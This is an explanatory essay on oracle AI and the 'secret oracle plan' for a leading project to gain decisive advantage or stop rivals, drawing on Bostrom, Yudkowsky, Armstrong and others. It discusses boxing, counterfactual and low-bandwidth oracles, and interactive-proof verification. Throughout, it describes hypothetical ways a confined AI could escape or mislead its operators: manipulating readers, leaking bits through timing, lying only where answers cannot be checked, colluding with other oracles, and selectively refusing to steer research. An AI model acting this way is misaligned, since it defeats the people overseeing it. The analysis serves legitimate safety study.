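# Oracle AI as a Secret Strategic Asset for a Leading Project

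## What an oracle AI is and how the secret plan was meant to work

An oracle AI is an artificial intelligence that affects the world only by answering questions, leaving people to decide what to do with the answers. *Oracle AI*, an encyclopedia entry on the AI safety and rationality forum LessWrong, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Writers on AI safety took up the idea because a machine that can only answer questions looked easier to control than one that can act. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI, though still dangerous.

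Part of the danger came from the oracle's owners. An oracle far more intelligent than any human could give them designs and strategies that nobody else had, and if they kept those answers secret, they might gain a commanding lead over the rest of the world. They might also use that lead for a narrower purpose, to stop other projects from building an AI that no one could control. No single author set out this strategy in full. "The secret oracle plan" is a name for ideas scattered across many passages, most of them by Bostrom or by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI under control.

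### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

Bostrom sorted advanced AIs into types, which he called castes. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 15* summarises the relevant chapter of his 2014 book and gives three of them roughly as follows:

- An oracle does nothing but answer questions.
- A genie carries out a high-level command, then waits for the next one.
- A sovereign acts on its own in the world, in pursuit of goals that may reach far into the future.

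The castes differ more in how humans supervise them than in what they could achieve. Bostrom thought each could more or less emulate the others. For example, an oracle can write out the plan a genie would have executed, and people can carry it out. He also remarked that anyone planning to confine a genie tightly might do better to give it less access to the world and ask it for blueprints.

Yudkowsky classified oracles differently. In the mid-2010s he wrote many of the AI entries on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. Arbital's *Oracle* classes oracles as a subtype of genie, and Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* lists them as one variety of a broader class. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system with competence across many fields, and a task-directed AGI follows a series of human orders, each of which it can complete with bounded effort and resources. Yudkowsky's *Open subproblems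 in aligning a Task-based AGI* (2016) noted that MIRI and related organisations had recently become more interested in technical work on such systems. Most of what Yudkowsky wrote about using AI to stop rivals concerns task-directed systems in general, so it applies to oracles only as far as answers can replace actions.

An oracle is defined by its output, which is answers to questions, so its internal workings can vary. Bostrom counted a pocket calculator as a narrow oracle. A general oracle might be a passive tool or a rational agent with goals of its own that it can pursue only through its answers. In an early essay, *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky argued that a powerful question-answerer has to acquire information and find good answers among a vast number of bad ones, which takes strong optimisation whatever the machine is called. If he was right, such a machine is still dangerous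 when its output is restricted to answers, and its owners need further precautions.

The usual precaution is confinement, or boxing, which places physical and informational limits on what a system can reach, learn or send out. Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* illustrates this with a dialogue. Alice proposes to seal the computer in a chamber on the Moon, with no robot arms and a single radio link for its answers. When Bob objects that the machine might exploit the radio waves from its own circuits, she puts it inside three layers of simulation and withholds all information about its hardware. She then limits its answers to a few bits. Bostrom's book lists milder restrictions, such as having an oracle answer only in one domain, give only probabilities or a yes or no, or refuse to answer when it predicts that the answer would lead to disaster. Such restrictions make an oracle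 less useful. Alice ends up with a machine that can only confirm theorems chosen in advance, which Bob accepts as safe but considers useless for the purpose.

### Why being first would matter

An oracle somewhat better than its competitors would be a good product. The secret oracle plan needs a much larger gap, and the idea that was supposed to supply it is the intelligence explosion, a rapid and self-reinforcing rise in machine intelligence that begins once AI does much of the work of improving AI. Bostrom expressed the speed of improvement as a ratio:

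rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort. At first, engineers supply nearly all the effort. At a point Bostrom called the crossover, the system begins to contribute more to its own improvement than its project and the outside world combined. From then on, every gain in intelligence adds to the effort behind the next.

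A simple model shows how much this can speed up growth. Let *I* stand for the system's capability and *c* for a constant amount of human effort, and suppose that recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to capability. While humans do the work, capability grows exponentially at the rate *cI*, and Bostrom set *c* so that it doubles every 18 months. After the crossover, the system adds its own effort and the rate becomes (*c* + *I*)*I*. The next doubling then takes about seven and a half months, and within 18 months of the crossover the system is a thousand times as capable as it was. Bostrom offered the model as an illustration and did not rule out a takeoff that lasts for years or decades. But if capability grows in roughly this way, a short head start can become a very large lead. As Katja Grace (2014) summarised his argument in *Superintelligence 7*, a second project that starts just behind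 the first might still be far inferior when the first reaches superintelligence.

The plan was meant to secure what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. Whoever controls the system holds the advantage. Grace pointed out that an AI could outperform all of humanity without giving anyone such an advantage if different parties controlled its many copies. Having the advantage also doesn't determine what its holder will do with it. *Superintelligence* (2014) gives the example of the United States at the end of the Second World War, which had such a lead in nuclear weapons. It could have tried to conquer the world, but the moral, economic, political and human consequences would have been too severe.

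Yudkowsky's circle had a different use of a lead in mind, the pivotal act. This is an action, usually made possible by advanced AI, that greatly improves humanity's prospects, typically by preventing others from building a catastrophic AI. Arbital's *Pivotal act* requires that the action make a large positive difference a billion years later. "Pivotal" once covered catastrophes as well, but by late 2021 researchers used it only for good events that change the whole situation. Curing cancer does not qualify, because it would leave the danger from AI unchanged, and neither does making a billion dollars on the stock market. A limited AI that prevented every hostile superintelligence from arising, even temporarily, would qualify. So would one that uploaded human researchers (copied their minds into computers) and ran them thousands of times faster so that they could work on AI safety without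 hurry.

### The plan step by step

With these terms in place, the secret oracle plan runs as follows.

1. One project builds a system well beyond human ability while its nearest rivals are still months or years behind.
2. The project confines the system and leaves it a single channel for answers.
3. A few operators, the only people with access to that channel, decide what to ask and read what comes back.
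4. The operators turn the answers into technology or strategy. The oracle supplies a design or a course of action, and humans build the one or carry out the other.
5. They act before any rival can match the system. They may seek dominance for themselves, or they may attempt a pivotal act and stop the other projects.
6. Until then they hide some or all of this. They might conceal only the code and the methods, or they might conceal that the system exists.

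The project has to start concealing its achievements early, even though concealment is last in the list, because a rival who learns of them in time can copy them or race to overtake the project.

Much of the material for the first and last steps comes from Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, a memo he wrote in November 2017 and MIRI's staff published in 2022. It lists the qualities a trustworthy AGI project would need, including research closure (the ability to keep results from spreading) and operational security against theft. The table lists each step's source.

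| Step | Where it comes from | What the text contributes |
|---|---|---|
| One project gets ahead | *Superintelligence*; Yudkowsky's memo | Bostrom argues that the leading project may gain a decisive advantage even without a fast takeoff. Yudkowsky asks for a lead of at least a year. |
| It confines its system | Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom; *Superintelligence* | Both discuss methods of boxing an oracle. |
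| A few operators ask questions | Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom; *Superintelligence 15* | Humans control the questions, and may misuse an oracle that works as intended. |
| They turn answers into technology or strategy | *Superintelligence*; Arbital | Bostrom treats the oracle as a source of great power. Yudkowsky doubts that answers get a project far enough. |
| They act before rivals catch up | *Superintelligence*, in Grace's summary; Arbital; Yudkowsky's memo | Bostrom supplies the decisive strategic advantage, Arbital the pivotal act. The memo wants the least capable AGI that can stop the next project. |
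| They hide some or all of it | *Superintelligence*, in Grace's summary; Yudkowsky's memo | Authorities would struggle to trace a small project that was secret from the outset. Yudkowsky demands closure and security. |

None of these texts contains all six steps. The closest is a strategy summary that MIRI shared in 2017 and that Rob Bensinger, a MIRI employee, quoted in the comments under Yudkowsky's memo. In it, MIRI reasoned backwards from a good long-term future. To reach one, MIRI argued, humanity first needs a stable period in which to think, which requires someone to end the immediate danger from AI. MIRI thought the most likely way to do this was to develop a technology with the help of a task-directed AGI, which would automate a fairly small set of scientific and engineering tasks. The project in charge would need closure, strong security and a technological edge, including enough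 of a lead to spend substantial time on safety. MIRI knew of no existing project that met all its conditions.

This is close to the secret oracle plan, but with the large difference that the machine in MIRI's summary carries out tasks. Replacing that machine with an oracle is an inference. It is a natural one, since Arbital classifies oracles as task-directed systems, but Yudkowsky resisted it because he doubted that an oracle would suffice. In the dialogue about Alice's Moon computer, Bob says that getting from a question-answering AI to a safer world "seems a lot harder" than getting there with an AI that can act and build things.

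Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom did not recommend the plan either. They wrote that the first group to own an oracle could become very powerful, and they described this as a danger of the technology. In his book, Bostrom similarly notes that an oracle might give its operator a decisive strategic advantage and would offer little protection if the operator used it foolishly. So the account of how an oracle's owners could win comes largely from people who were warning about that outcome, while the argument for stopping rivals comes from someone who expected to need a different kind of machine.

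### Why a small laboratory

In much of this writing, the imagined owner is a closed laboratory that makes a sudden breakthrough, and rarely a company with millions of customers. The main reason is the expected speed of progress. If a system goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in weeks, there is almost no time when it is good enough to sell but still too weak to be decisive, and a project that expects to reach superintelligence next month has little reason to look for customers. Bostrom also thought the work might not need many people. In *Superintelligence*, he wrote that the ingredients could accumulate over decades in the open scientific literature until one person or a handful of people supplied the final insight and made the pieces work together. He would not rule out a lone hacker. He also suggested a tactical reason to focus on such cases, which was that activists who want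 the greatest effect might plan for scenarios in which large players are not paying attention, since their own efforts would count for more there.

These writers discussed commercial AI but gave it little strategic weight. Arbital's *Pivotal act* considers the argument that consumers want voice-operated assistants, so companies will build those and leave general AI alone. It responds with the analogy of a deck of cards in which a few aces stand for superintelligences. Dealing any number of ordinary cards first leaves the aces in the deck. Yudkowsky goes further in his memo, saying that power over a project must not rest with people who want "an AGI in every household".

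Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who contributed a dissenting note to Grace's guide, thought the whole scenario unlikely. He argued that small groups usually sell or lease a new technology because it becomes more useful as more people use it. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Grace added, as a comparison, that if one person had invented writing, keeping it secret to seize power would probably have been a mistake, even if it had looked promising at the time.

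Larger organisations than the small laboratory were also candidates. Bostrom expected governments to take an interest and perhaps to nationalise a promising project. In its summary, MIRI allowed for anything from a small Silicon Valley startup to a large multinational collaboration. In 2017, Yudkowsky assessed two projects by name, Google's DeepMind and OpenAI. Bostrom also distinguished the number of people who work on a project from the number who control it. The secret oracle plan can work with a large workforce, provided that few people choose the questions and see the answers.

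## How answers could become power

An oracle can't build or buy anything, so its owners gain power only when people act on its answers. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom expected that power to be immense, and thought the first group with a superintelligent oracle could use it to block rivals. Bostrom's warning about misuse applies even to a perfectly confined oracle, because its operators can still ask it for whatever they want.

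Several steps lie between a question and its effect on the world, and any of them can fail or take too long. Suppose a project asks its oracle to design a computer chip that runs AI systems ten times as fast as its rivals' chips. The operators have to choose the question, get the design out of the box, check it and find a way to make the chip. They then have to do something useful with the chips before other projects get them too.

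### Predictions and problems

In their 2012 paper, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish between predictions, where someone asks the oracle what an action would lead to ("What would happen if we made this chip with thinner wires?"), and problems, where someone asks it how to achieve a goal ("How can we make a chip ten times as fast?"). They thought problems were more dangerous when only a few people controlled the oracle.

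Someone who asks an oracle for a prediction must already have a plan and learns only how it would turn out, while someone who asks it to solve a problem needs only a goal. A small group that wants to seize power but doesn't know how would therefore gain much more from solutions than from predictions. The group could partly make up for this by proposing a hundred plans, asking for a prediction about each and keeping the best one, but it would still be choosing among plans that people had thought of.

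Predictions also suit a safer kind of oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assumed the worst about the machine, namely that it is arbitrarily intelligent, wants to escape and can always find some answer that would persuade people to release it. Their counterfactual oracle removes the incentive to give that answer. Normally, an automatic system shuts the oracle down without any reward before anyone reads what it wrote. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from everyone, waits to see what happens in the world and rewards the oracle for accuracy:

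reward = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*)

Here *o* is the oracle's answer and *F* is the true value of what it had to predict. *I* equals 1 when the system hides the answer and 0 when people read it. *S* is a scoring rule, such as minus the squared error, that gives an honest estimate the highest expected score. The oracle gets a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it gets no reward for manipulating readers. It can therefore safely give answers of any length.

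This design has drawbacks for anyone who wants to use the answers to gain power. The oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its prediction, and acting on the prediction changes what happens. Armstrong and O'Rourke showed the effect with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw a prediction, the company earned a fixed amount. If investors and customers saw it, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the predicted profit. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. With training, the network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for public ones.

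The other drawback is that someone has to find out the true value. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if people try the treatment and record the result whenever the system hides the answer. A project with such an oracle would still need laboratories and time for experiments.

### Getting a design out of the box

The request for a faster chip requires a long answer. Under the strictest form of confinement, the oracle may only say yes or no, and each answer carries at most one bit of information. Suppose a full description of the chip fits into one megabyte, which is 8 million bits. If the operators get one answer a minute, day and night, they need 8 million minutes, or about 15 years. That is far longer than the lead of a year or so that Yudkowsky wanted a project to have. At 1,000 bits a minute, the same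 file takes less than six days, but each message is long enough to contain an argument or a threat.

Operators can save almost all of this time by having people make the design and using the oracle only to judge it. Bostrom suggested a similar approach for AI designs, asking an oracle whether it could find a significant flaw in a proposed design and explain it in twenty words or fewer. The table shows how long various requests would take at one bit a minute, assuming explanations use a vocabulary of 10,000 words, or about 13 bits a word.

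| Request | Bits needed | Time at one bit a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Does this design have a serious flaw? | 1 | 1 minute |
| Which of these 1,024 designs is best? | 10 | 10 minutes |
| Which of a million components is the faulty one? | 20 | 20 minutes |
| Explain the flaw in twenty words | about 270 | about 4½ hours |
| Give the complete design | 8 million | about 15 years |

The oracle's answers can be short because the engineers have already supplied the other 8 million bits, but this means the project gives up most of the oracle's inventiveness. If none of the 1,024 designs is ten times as fast as existing chips, the oracle can't change that by picking the best one. The engineers could correct a flaw and ask again, and many rounds of this might lead to something they would never have found alone. However, each round needs new human work, so the project would advance only as fast as its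 engineers could work.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, works this way. It chooses from a list of answers that people have judged safe in advance, such as research projects they might fund. People need a comparison to judge how good its choice was, so Armstrong and O'Rourke suggested funding the recommended project alongside one picked at random and rewarding the oracle based on the difference between their results. The oracle can't be rewarded until both projects have produced results.

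They also warned against getting a long answer by asking for it in pieces. Suppose people consider any message of up to five bits safe, but a question has 1,024 possible answers, so the reply takes ten bits. They might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest. Each half would be harmless, but the oracles could work together to make the whole message dangerous. Splitting is safe only if people can verify each piece before asking for the next. The same objection applies to the chip. Nobody can tell whether a single bit of a design file is right, and after 15 years of yes-or-no answers the operators would have the same megabyte they could have accepted all at once. So with the extreme restriction, the project would lose its lead and might gain little safety.

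### Checking the answer

A project in a hurry would probably accept the whole file and try to check it. How hard that is depends on the subject. A mathematical proof may take great insight to find, but a simple program can check it. The engineers could simulate the chip and test parts of the design, but a simulation would reveal only the faults it could represent.

When checking every answer would take too much work, Bostrom proposed verifying a random sample. If all the sampled answers are correct, most of the others probably are too. He noted that this works only for answers people could verify, since a deceptive oracle could tell the truth about those and lie about the rest. He also suggested putting the same question to several oracles with slightly different code and information, and showing people the answers only if they all agreed. Oracles that can't communicate will find it hard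 to coordinate on the same lie, but they can easily agree by telling the truth.

All of this takes up the time of the few people who are allowed to read the answers. *Superintelligence 15* points out that supervision takes little time if people check on an AI once a day while it does an enormous amount of work by itself, but is very slow if they have to understand every decision. A closely supervised system might then lose to a more autonomous one, even if the supervision was justified as protection against catastrophe. An oracle needs more human attention than most systems because people have to take every action themselves.

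### From a design to a working chip

Once the operators trust the design, they have to make the chip. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, models competition between two economies, one of which leads in AI. It estimates how quickly a hardware lead fades from the construction times for existing kinds of facility, which are 2.5 to 6.5 years for a chip plant and 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data centre. If the oracle's chip needs a new kind of plant, a project with a one-year lead will lose that lead before production starts. The project would do much better with a chip that existing plants could make, if it could persuade their owners to make it.

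These figures come from ordinary construction projects, so they don't measure how fast an AI's idea could become a working product. An oracle might well suggest quicker ways to build a plant, but people would still have to try them with equipment and materials they had or could get. A technical note from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving describes a similar limit on economic growth in general. In its model, machines that produce more machines make a very large takeoff possible, but its size also depends on investment, how fast the machines wear out, and whether land, energy or materials run short.

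Others also employ most of the necessary workers and own most of the necessary factories. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes a scenario in which superintelligent American AIs tell workers in Germany how to use existing factories there to build robots. This is close to what an oracle does, because the AI supplies instructions and people carry them out. But the robots end up in Germany, and the German firms might also keep most of the profit if several AI companies compete to give the instructions.

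Some answers can be used without building a factory. If the project had asked for a better method of training AI instead of a better chip, it could have used the method on the computers it already had. This is the fastest way for an answer to become power, and it could improve the oracle too. Sytsma cites a 2025 estimate by Eth and Davidson that advances in software double the effective computing power available to AI about every six months. If AI took over the research, a doubling might take only one or two months. Sytsma assumed that the leader would keep about a quarter of this acceleration as a lead over its rival and lose the rest as ideas spread. The project's owners would still have to turn a better oracle into influence over anything else.

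### From an advantage to dominance

Christiano estimated that a billion-dollar team would need something like a 10,000-fold gain in productivity. A billion dollars multiplied by 10,000 is $10 trillion, about a tenth of what the world economy now produces in a year. In the comments under Katja Grace's guide, Christiano acknowledged that even this gain would leave the team with a modest fraction of world output. With a 1,000-fold gain, the team would still be smaller than the world's militaries.

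The commenter diegocaleiro thought Christiano was asking for too much. He argued that a project doesn't need half the world economy if it can overpower a well-chosen part of it, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, and that it might also steal wealth faster than the rest of the world created it. Christiano replied that the project would have to be better at theft than everyone else. War requires large investments in people and equipment, and AI seemed to him better suited to productive work. He thought others were much more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets by force than the firm was to rob the world without serious consequences.

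He did allow for one way a small group could win, which was a sudden change in the value of different resources. If AI research became far more important than anything else, for example, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90%. He considered this unlikely, but he agreed with Bostrom that very fast progress could give a project a decisive advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. So they disagreed mainly about how likely such a jump was.

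The military version of the argument fits an oracle better than the economic one, since strategic advice needs no new factories. Another commenter, JoshuaFox, pointed to Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire with a few hundred men. Others objected that the Spaniards relied on disease, hostages and many local allies. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that an AI could have allies too, and might act as a strategic adviser to one side in a human war. An oracle's owners could offer such advice from the beginning, but they would need a faction willing to follow it, which would give many more people a say in how the answers were used.

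An edge in a single field is also easier to counter than a general one. *Superintelligence 8* is the same reading group's guide to Bostrom's chapter on the abilities an AI might use to take over. In the discussion under it, one participant worried about a system that could only trade shares but won trillions of dollars. Another replied that the world would close the stock markets before letting one trader dominate them, and that buyers would go back to signing paper on a trading floor. Changing the rules is less effective against a weapon design or a way to break into computers, which is why replies to Christiano tended to turn to war and theft. A pivotal act might need less than general dominance, because its purpose is to stop other AI projects.

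Bostrom's case for a general advantage assumes that much greater intelligence brings much greater power. The computer scientist Ernest Davis questioned this in a review that the guide quotes. Bostrom had argued that humans came to dominate other animals through a fairly small increase in the size and complexity of the brain. Davis replied that the much larger increases earlier in evolution had no such effect. He asked whether a supercomputer might be to a human as an elephant is to a mouse, rather than as a human is to a mouse. His objection makes an oracle's ability to answer hard questions weak evidence of what its owners could do, though it doesn't rule out a powerful oracle.

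Forethought examined whether one company could use a temporary monopoly on advanced AI to acquire more physical capital than the rest of the world combined. The world's productive capital is worth about $400 trillion. If the company starts with $1 trillion and has nine months before rivals catch up, its capital has to double every month, since nine doublings bring it to $512 trillion. Forethought expected capital to double about once a year just after AGI arrives, and at that rate the same growth would take almost nine years. According to a later note, faster growth is more plausible if a rapid improvement in AI software comes first.

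A monthly doubling would require machines far more productive than those in the example in Coefficient Giving's note, where $2 of machines produce $1 of output a year. At that rate, if the owner continuously turns all the output into more machines that never wear out, the stock doubles in about 17 months. To double in one month, each dollar of machines would have to produce more than $8 of new machines a year, about 17 times the $0.50 in the example.

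More optimistic accounts usually assume that a country is using the AI and that the AI can do physical work. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, argues that "no godlike advances are necessary" for a decisive military advantage. Aschenbrenner expected robot factories to multiply and produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones, leaving older militaries hopelessly outclassed within years. He granted that many frictions might slow this.

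In Sytsma's model, an early lead can grow into lasting dominance or fade away, depending on how strongly technology, its use and investment reinforce one another. The model assumes, however, that AI can replace human labour completely, while an oracle by definition replaces only the work of figuring out what to do. That limit weakens one of the better arguments for a runaway lead. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argued that spies and imitators work at ordinary human speed, so they couldn't keep up with a country whose technology and economy advanced a hundred times faster than normal. An oracle's owners would also have to build and test everything at human speed, unless they used its answers to create machines that could act without them.

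## Whether answers alone could stop rival projects

A project can stop its rivals without outgrowing the world economy, so a pivotal act looks like the most realistic use for an oracle. Yudkowsky doubted that answers would be enough even for this, and gave his reasons in Arbital's dialogue between Alice and Bob about the sealed computer on the Moon. The second half consists of one-line notes that he never wrote up, but they are clear enough to follow.

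### Alice's box

Bob first objects that wanting only to answer questions is itself a goal, and one that programmers would find hard to define. If they get it wrong, the machine will have a different goal. Alice is sure that this goal must at least be easier to get right than most, and Bob asks how much easier. A genie, an AI that could act in the world, might build its own nanotechnology (machines on the scale of molecules) and protect humanity from other superintelligences for a while. A project that settles for an oracle gives up part of its chance of doing that. Bob thinks this is a bad trade if the oracle is only 0.01% safer than a genie, or 99.9% as difficult to build.

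The project could try to regain the lost power by asking the oracle how to build the nanotechnology, or by having it write the code for a genie. Bob replies that such a machine is an oracle in name only. It would be as useful as a genie, but no easier to build safely.

Alice then seals the machine on the Moon and hides its hardware from it. From here on, each precaution meets a new objection.

| Alice's precaution | Bob's objection |
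|---|---|
| Seal the machine in and hide its hardware from it | It can manipulate the people who read its answers. |
| Tell it nothing about humans | It may deduce a great deal from its own code. |
| Allow only a few bits per answer | It can send extra information through the timing of its answers. |
| Control the timing | A few bits are too few to do anything interesting. |
| Ask which of two policies would better get the world out of danger from AI | It may choose the one that leads to a hostile AI. |
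| Ask only for proofs of theorems chosen in advance, and let out only a 0 or a 1 | This might really be safe, but it is useless. |

The objection to having the machine choose between two policies is the least obvious. Its answer is a single bit, which is too short to contain a threat or an argument but can decide a great deal when the question is which way humanity should go. Alice assumes that her machine can't make deals with AIs that don't exist yet. Bob replies that there is a proof that it can coordinate with them, so any answer might steer the future towards a hostile AI.

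Alice's last design, the Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle, takes the choice away from the machine. It is named after the standard axioms of set theory, on which mathematicians base most of their subject. The operators pick a statement for the AI to prove from those axioms. A verifier, a simple program that checks each step, reports 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't. Thermite then destroys the verifier, and nobody ever reads the proof. The AI can't obtain a 1 for a statement that doesn't follow from the axioms, so it can only decide whether to supply a proof.

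Alice suggests asking whether the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, is provable. Bob asks how that will save the world. She says the machine could take mathematics further than humans would in two hundred years. He agrees that some fields might be decades ahead, but thinks MIRI's field would have gained a week or a month, because its researchers spend most of their time thinking up theorems and very little wondering whether a particular one is true. Alice then offers to let the machine suggest theorems too, but Bob's fears return, because a machine that can propose a framework for future AIs has many ways to hide a trap in it.

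### The dilemma

The general argument behind the dialogue runs roughly as follows.

1. To stop its rivals, a project needs something from the oracle that its own people couldn't have worked out in time.
2. People who couldn't have worked out an answer can't fully check it either.
3. An oracle with the wrong goals can use whatever people can't check to mislead them.
4. Operators can prevent this by leaving the oracle no choice about its output. But then they have to know exactly what to ask, and the answer adds too little to stop anyone.

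If all this is right, no project can safely rely on an untrusted oracle for a pivotal act. The argument doesn't apply to a trustworthy oracle, but making one requires much of the work that people hoped to avoid by building an oracle. Yudkowsky advised anyone proposing a restricted AI to explain in detail how they would use it to save the world. He expected the plan, once detailed, to turn out either not very safe or not very useful.

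For a large class of problems, people can check answers they couldn't have found, so the claim that they can't is the easiest to attack. Anyone can try a combination on a lock, however long it would have taken them to guess it. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists Bostrom's thoughts on this and notes that some of an oracle's answers would be easy to check. It also lists the dangers that an oracle might still manipulate its users into asking easy, useless questions, or change the world to make its questions easier to answer. The secret oracle plan depends on whether any answer that people can check is also powerful enough to stop other projects.

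### Answers that people can check

One candidate would be the design of a safe AI that is simple enough for people to check. A safe AI that can act would make up for the oracle's weakness, but checking the design would be hard. A short program can behave in complicated ways once it starts learning, so people who understand every line may still not know what it will do. Without a definition of "safe" to compare the design with, they also face the same hidden trap that Bob feared. An oracle would save researchers a great deal of searching if they had such a definition and could test a design against it.

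Some defenders of oracles were more concerned with whether a safe one could compete. The charity evaluator Holden Karnofsky had criticised MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, for neglecting what he called tool AI. His example was Google Maps, which works out a route and shows it to the user, who can then ignore it. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Yudkowsky treated the proposal as a planning oracle that doesn't modify itself. In 2019, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thought that two objections from this debate could be overcome: that nobody knew how to build a safe tool AI, and that a safe one would lose to AIs that act. He noted that most of the reasons for expecting a tool to lose came down to the greater power of systems that improve themselves. Those reasons would be much weaker if an oracle's operators could install improvements that it suggested. But a competitive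 oracle can mislead people just as well as an uncompetitive one, so this reply doesn't resolve the dilemma.

A more direct reply, posted on LessWrong in 2022, was to assume that the AI might be hostile, keep it in a box, and use interactive proofs to get more than single theorems out of it. In an interactive proof, the verifier asks questions that the prover can't predict, rather than only reading a text the prover hands over, as in an ordinary proof.

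In a textbook illustration, a colour-blind verifier has two balls that look the same to him. The prover says one is red and the other green. The verifier hides the balls behind his back, switches them or not at random, shows them again and asks whether he switched them. If the balls are the same colour, the prover can only guess, and she has less than one chance in a million of being right 20 times in a row. A run of 20 right answers therefore convinces the verifier that the colours differ, even though he can't see the difference himself and doesn't have to trust the prover.

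Computer scientists have shown that a verifier with access to randomness can use this method to confirm the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take an extremely long time. This class of problems, called PSPACE, includes finding perfect play in generalised versions of many board games.

Interactive proofs are especially useful for confirming that something doesn't exist. Suppose the operators write a mathematical specification for a faster chip and ask whether any design meets it. If one does, the AI can show it to the verifier. If none does, an interactive proof can still establish that. When the operators can trust both answers, they can extract a whole design. They first find the length of the shortest design that works. They then ask whether a working design of that length starts with 0, and if not, they know that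 it starts with 1. They repeat this for each remaining bit. A reader of the dialogue on Arbital had described a similar method.

Since the operators always take the first design in alphabetical order, only one sequence of answers is correct, and the AI can't choose which design they get. The verifier confirms every bit, which nobody could do for the megabyte-long chip file in the earlier example, so the operators have no reason to wait 15 years. They still need a bug-free verifier and a fixed schedule for the answers, so that the AI can't send messages through its timing. A careless specification could also lead to a bad chip, though not one the AI had planned.

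So this reply shows that powerful answers need not go unchecked, at least for questions that people can state mathematically. It is much less clear that any such question leads to a pivotal act. According to the proposal itself, the machine could design software and hardware to order, find security flaws and break codes, which would bring its owners money and power but wouldn't be enough to stop rival projects. Designs for molecular machines might be enough, but stating a question mathematically takes much of the understanding that people wanted from the oracle. In this case, someone would first have to describe what the machines should do and how to make them, and nobody knows how hard that is.

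The AI can also refuse to answer. If it proves some theorems and stays silent about others, its operators will tend to pursue the research where it helps, so it can steer them without giving a false answer. The proposal called this a potentially fatal obstacle. The operators might replace an AI they suspect of holding back, but they can't be sure which questions it could have answered. They might also decide in advance what to ask after each possible reply, but they would already need to know a route to the pivotal act to do that.

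### Why MIRI wanted a machine that acts

Bob's comparison between an oracle and a genie helps to explain why MIRI came to favour task-directed AGI. If confinement either fails to make an oracle safe or makes it useless, a project may do better to build a machine that can act and to restrict its tasks. MIRI had arrived at this kind of machine in its 2017 strategy summary, in the comments under Yudkowsky's memo, by reasoning backwards from a good long-term future to a technology that would end the immediate danger from AI. It wanted to end the danger first because it expected anyone who tried to fix the future in a hurry to make catastrophic mistakes. The remaining steps in its reasoning cover what building the machine would take.

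1. The project should build a "minimal aligned AGI", with only the abilities its tasks require, since every further ability makes alignment harder.
2. Besides a lead over others, the project needs to understand in detail which problems each part of its system is working on and how the parts interact.
3. Researchers therefore have to choose approaches that they can understand and align from the start. MIRI thought that most others would need years of extra work afterwards.

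MIRI directed its own research at the last of these. Bensinger warned readers not to mistake "minimal aligned" for "minimally aligned". MIRI wanted as much effort on safety as possible and only the capability the task required.

Nothing in this chain of reasoning rules out an oracle. If the scientific work mainly consists of finding a design, an oracle could find it and human engineers could build it. The wish for a minimal machine might even favour an oracle. The preference for a machine that acts rests on a separate view of Yudkowsky's, that an answer big enough to matter would be about as dangerous as the act itself.

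Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, questioned whether limited tasks are easier to make safe. Putting a strawberry on a plate without undesirable side effects may not be simpler than working out what humanity wants, because "undesirable" is very complex to define, while the goals of a given agent might have a fairly short mathematical description. Yudkowsky disagreed. He thought learning human preferences from data would be far harder than training an AI to accept correction, because people can be fooled and the data would come from AIs too weak to be dangerous. Kosoy's point also applies to oracles, since their designers would have to specify which effects of an answer are undesirable.

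By 2022, Yudkowsky was much more pessimistic and, according to Bensinger, regarded his past alignment research as a failure. He argued that year that there are no weak pivotal acts, meaning acts that an AI too weak to be dangerous could perform, but that would prevent anyone else from building a catastrophic AGI a year later. To illustrate the power required, he usually gave the example of burning all GPUs, the chips on which companies train AI. He didn't recommend this, and described it as a mild overestimate of what a project would have to do. He remarked that a sponge is perfectly safe, but building one doesn't stop the next laboratory. He was equally dismissive of having GPT-4 post scientifically literate arguments on Twitter, which is close to something an oracle could do.

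He reasoned that the other projects don't want to be stopped and are run by people about as capable as one's own. If a weak AI were enough to defeat them, humans could probably do it today without one. An AI that makes the difference must therefore be able to do something humans can't, so it can't be safe just because it is weak. This argument is plausible but not a proof. It rests partly on the fact that people have looked for a counterexample and not found one, and it depends on weakness being the only source of safety. An AI behind a verifier could be very powerful and still have no choice about its output, though the obstacle there is the lack of a suitable question to ask it.

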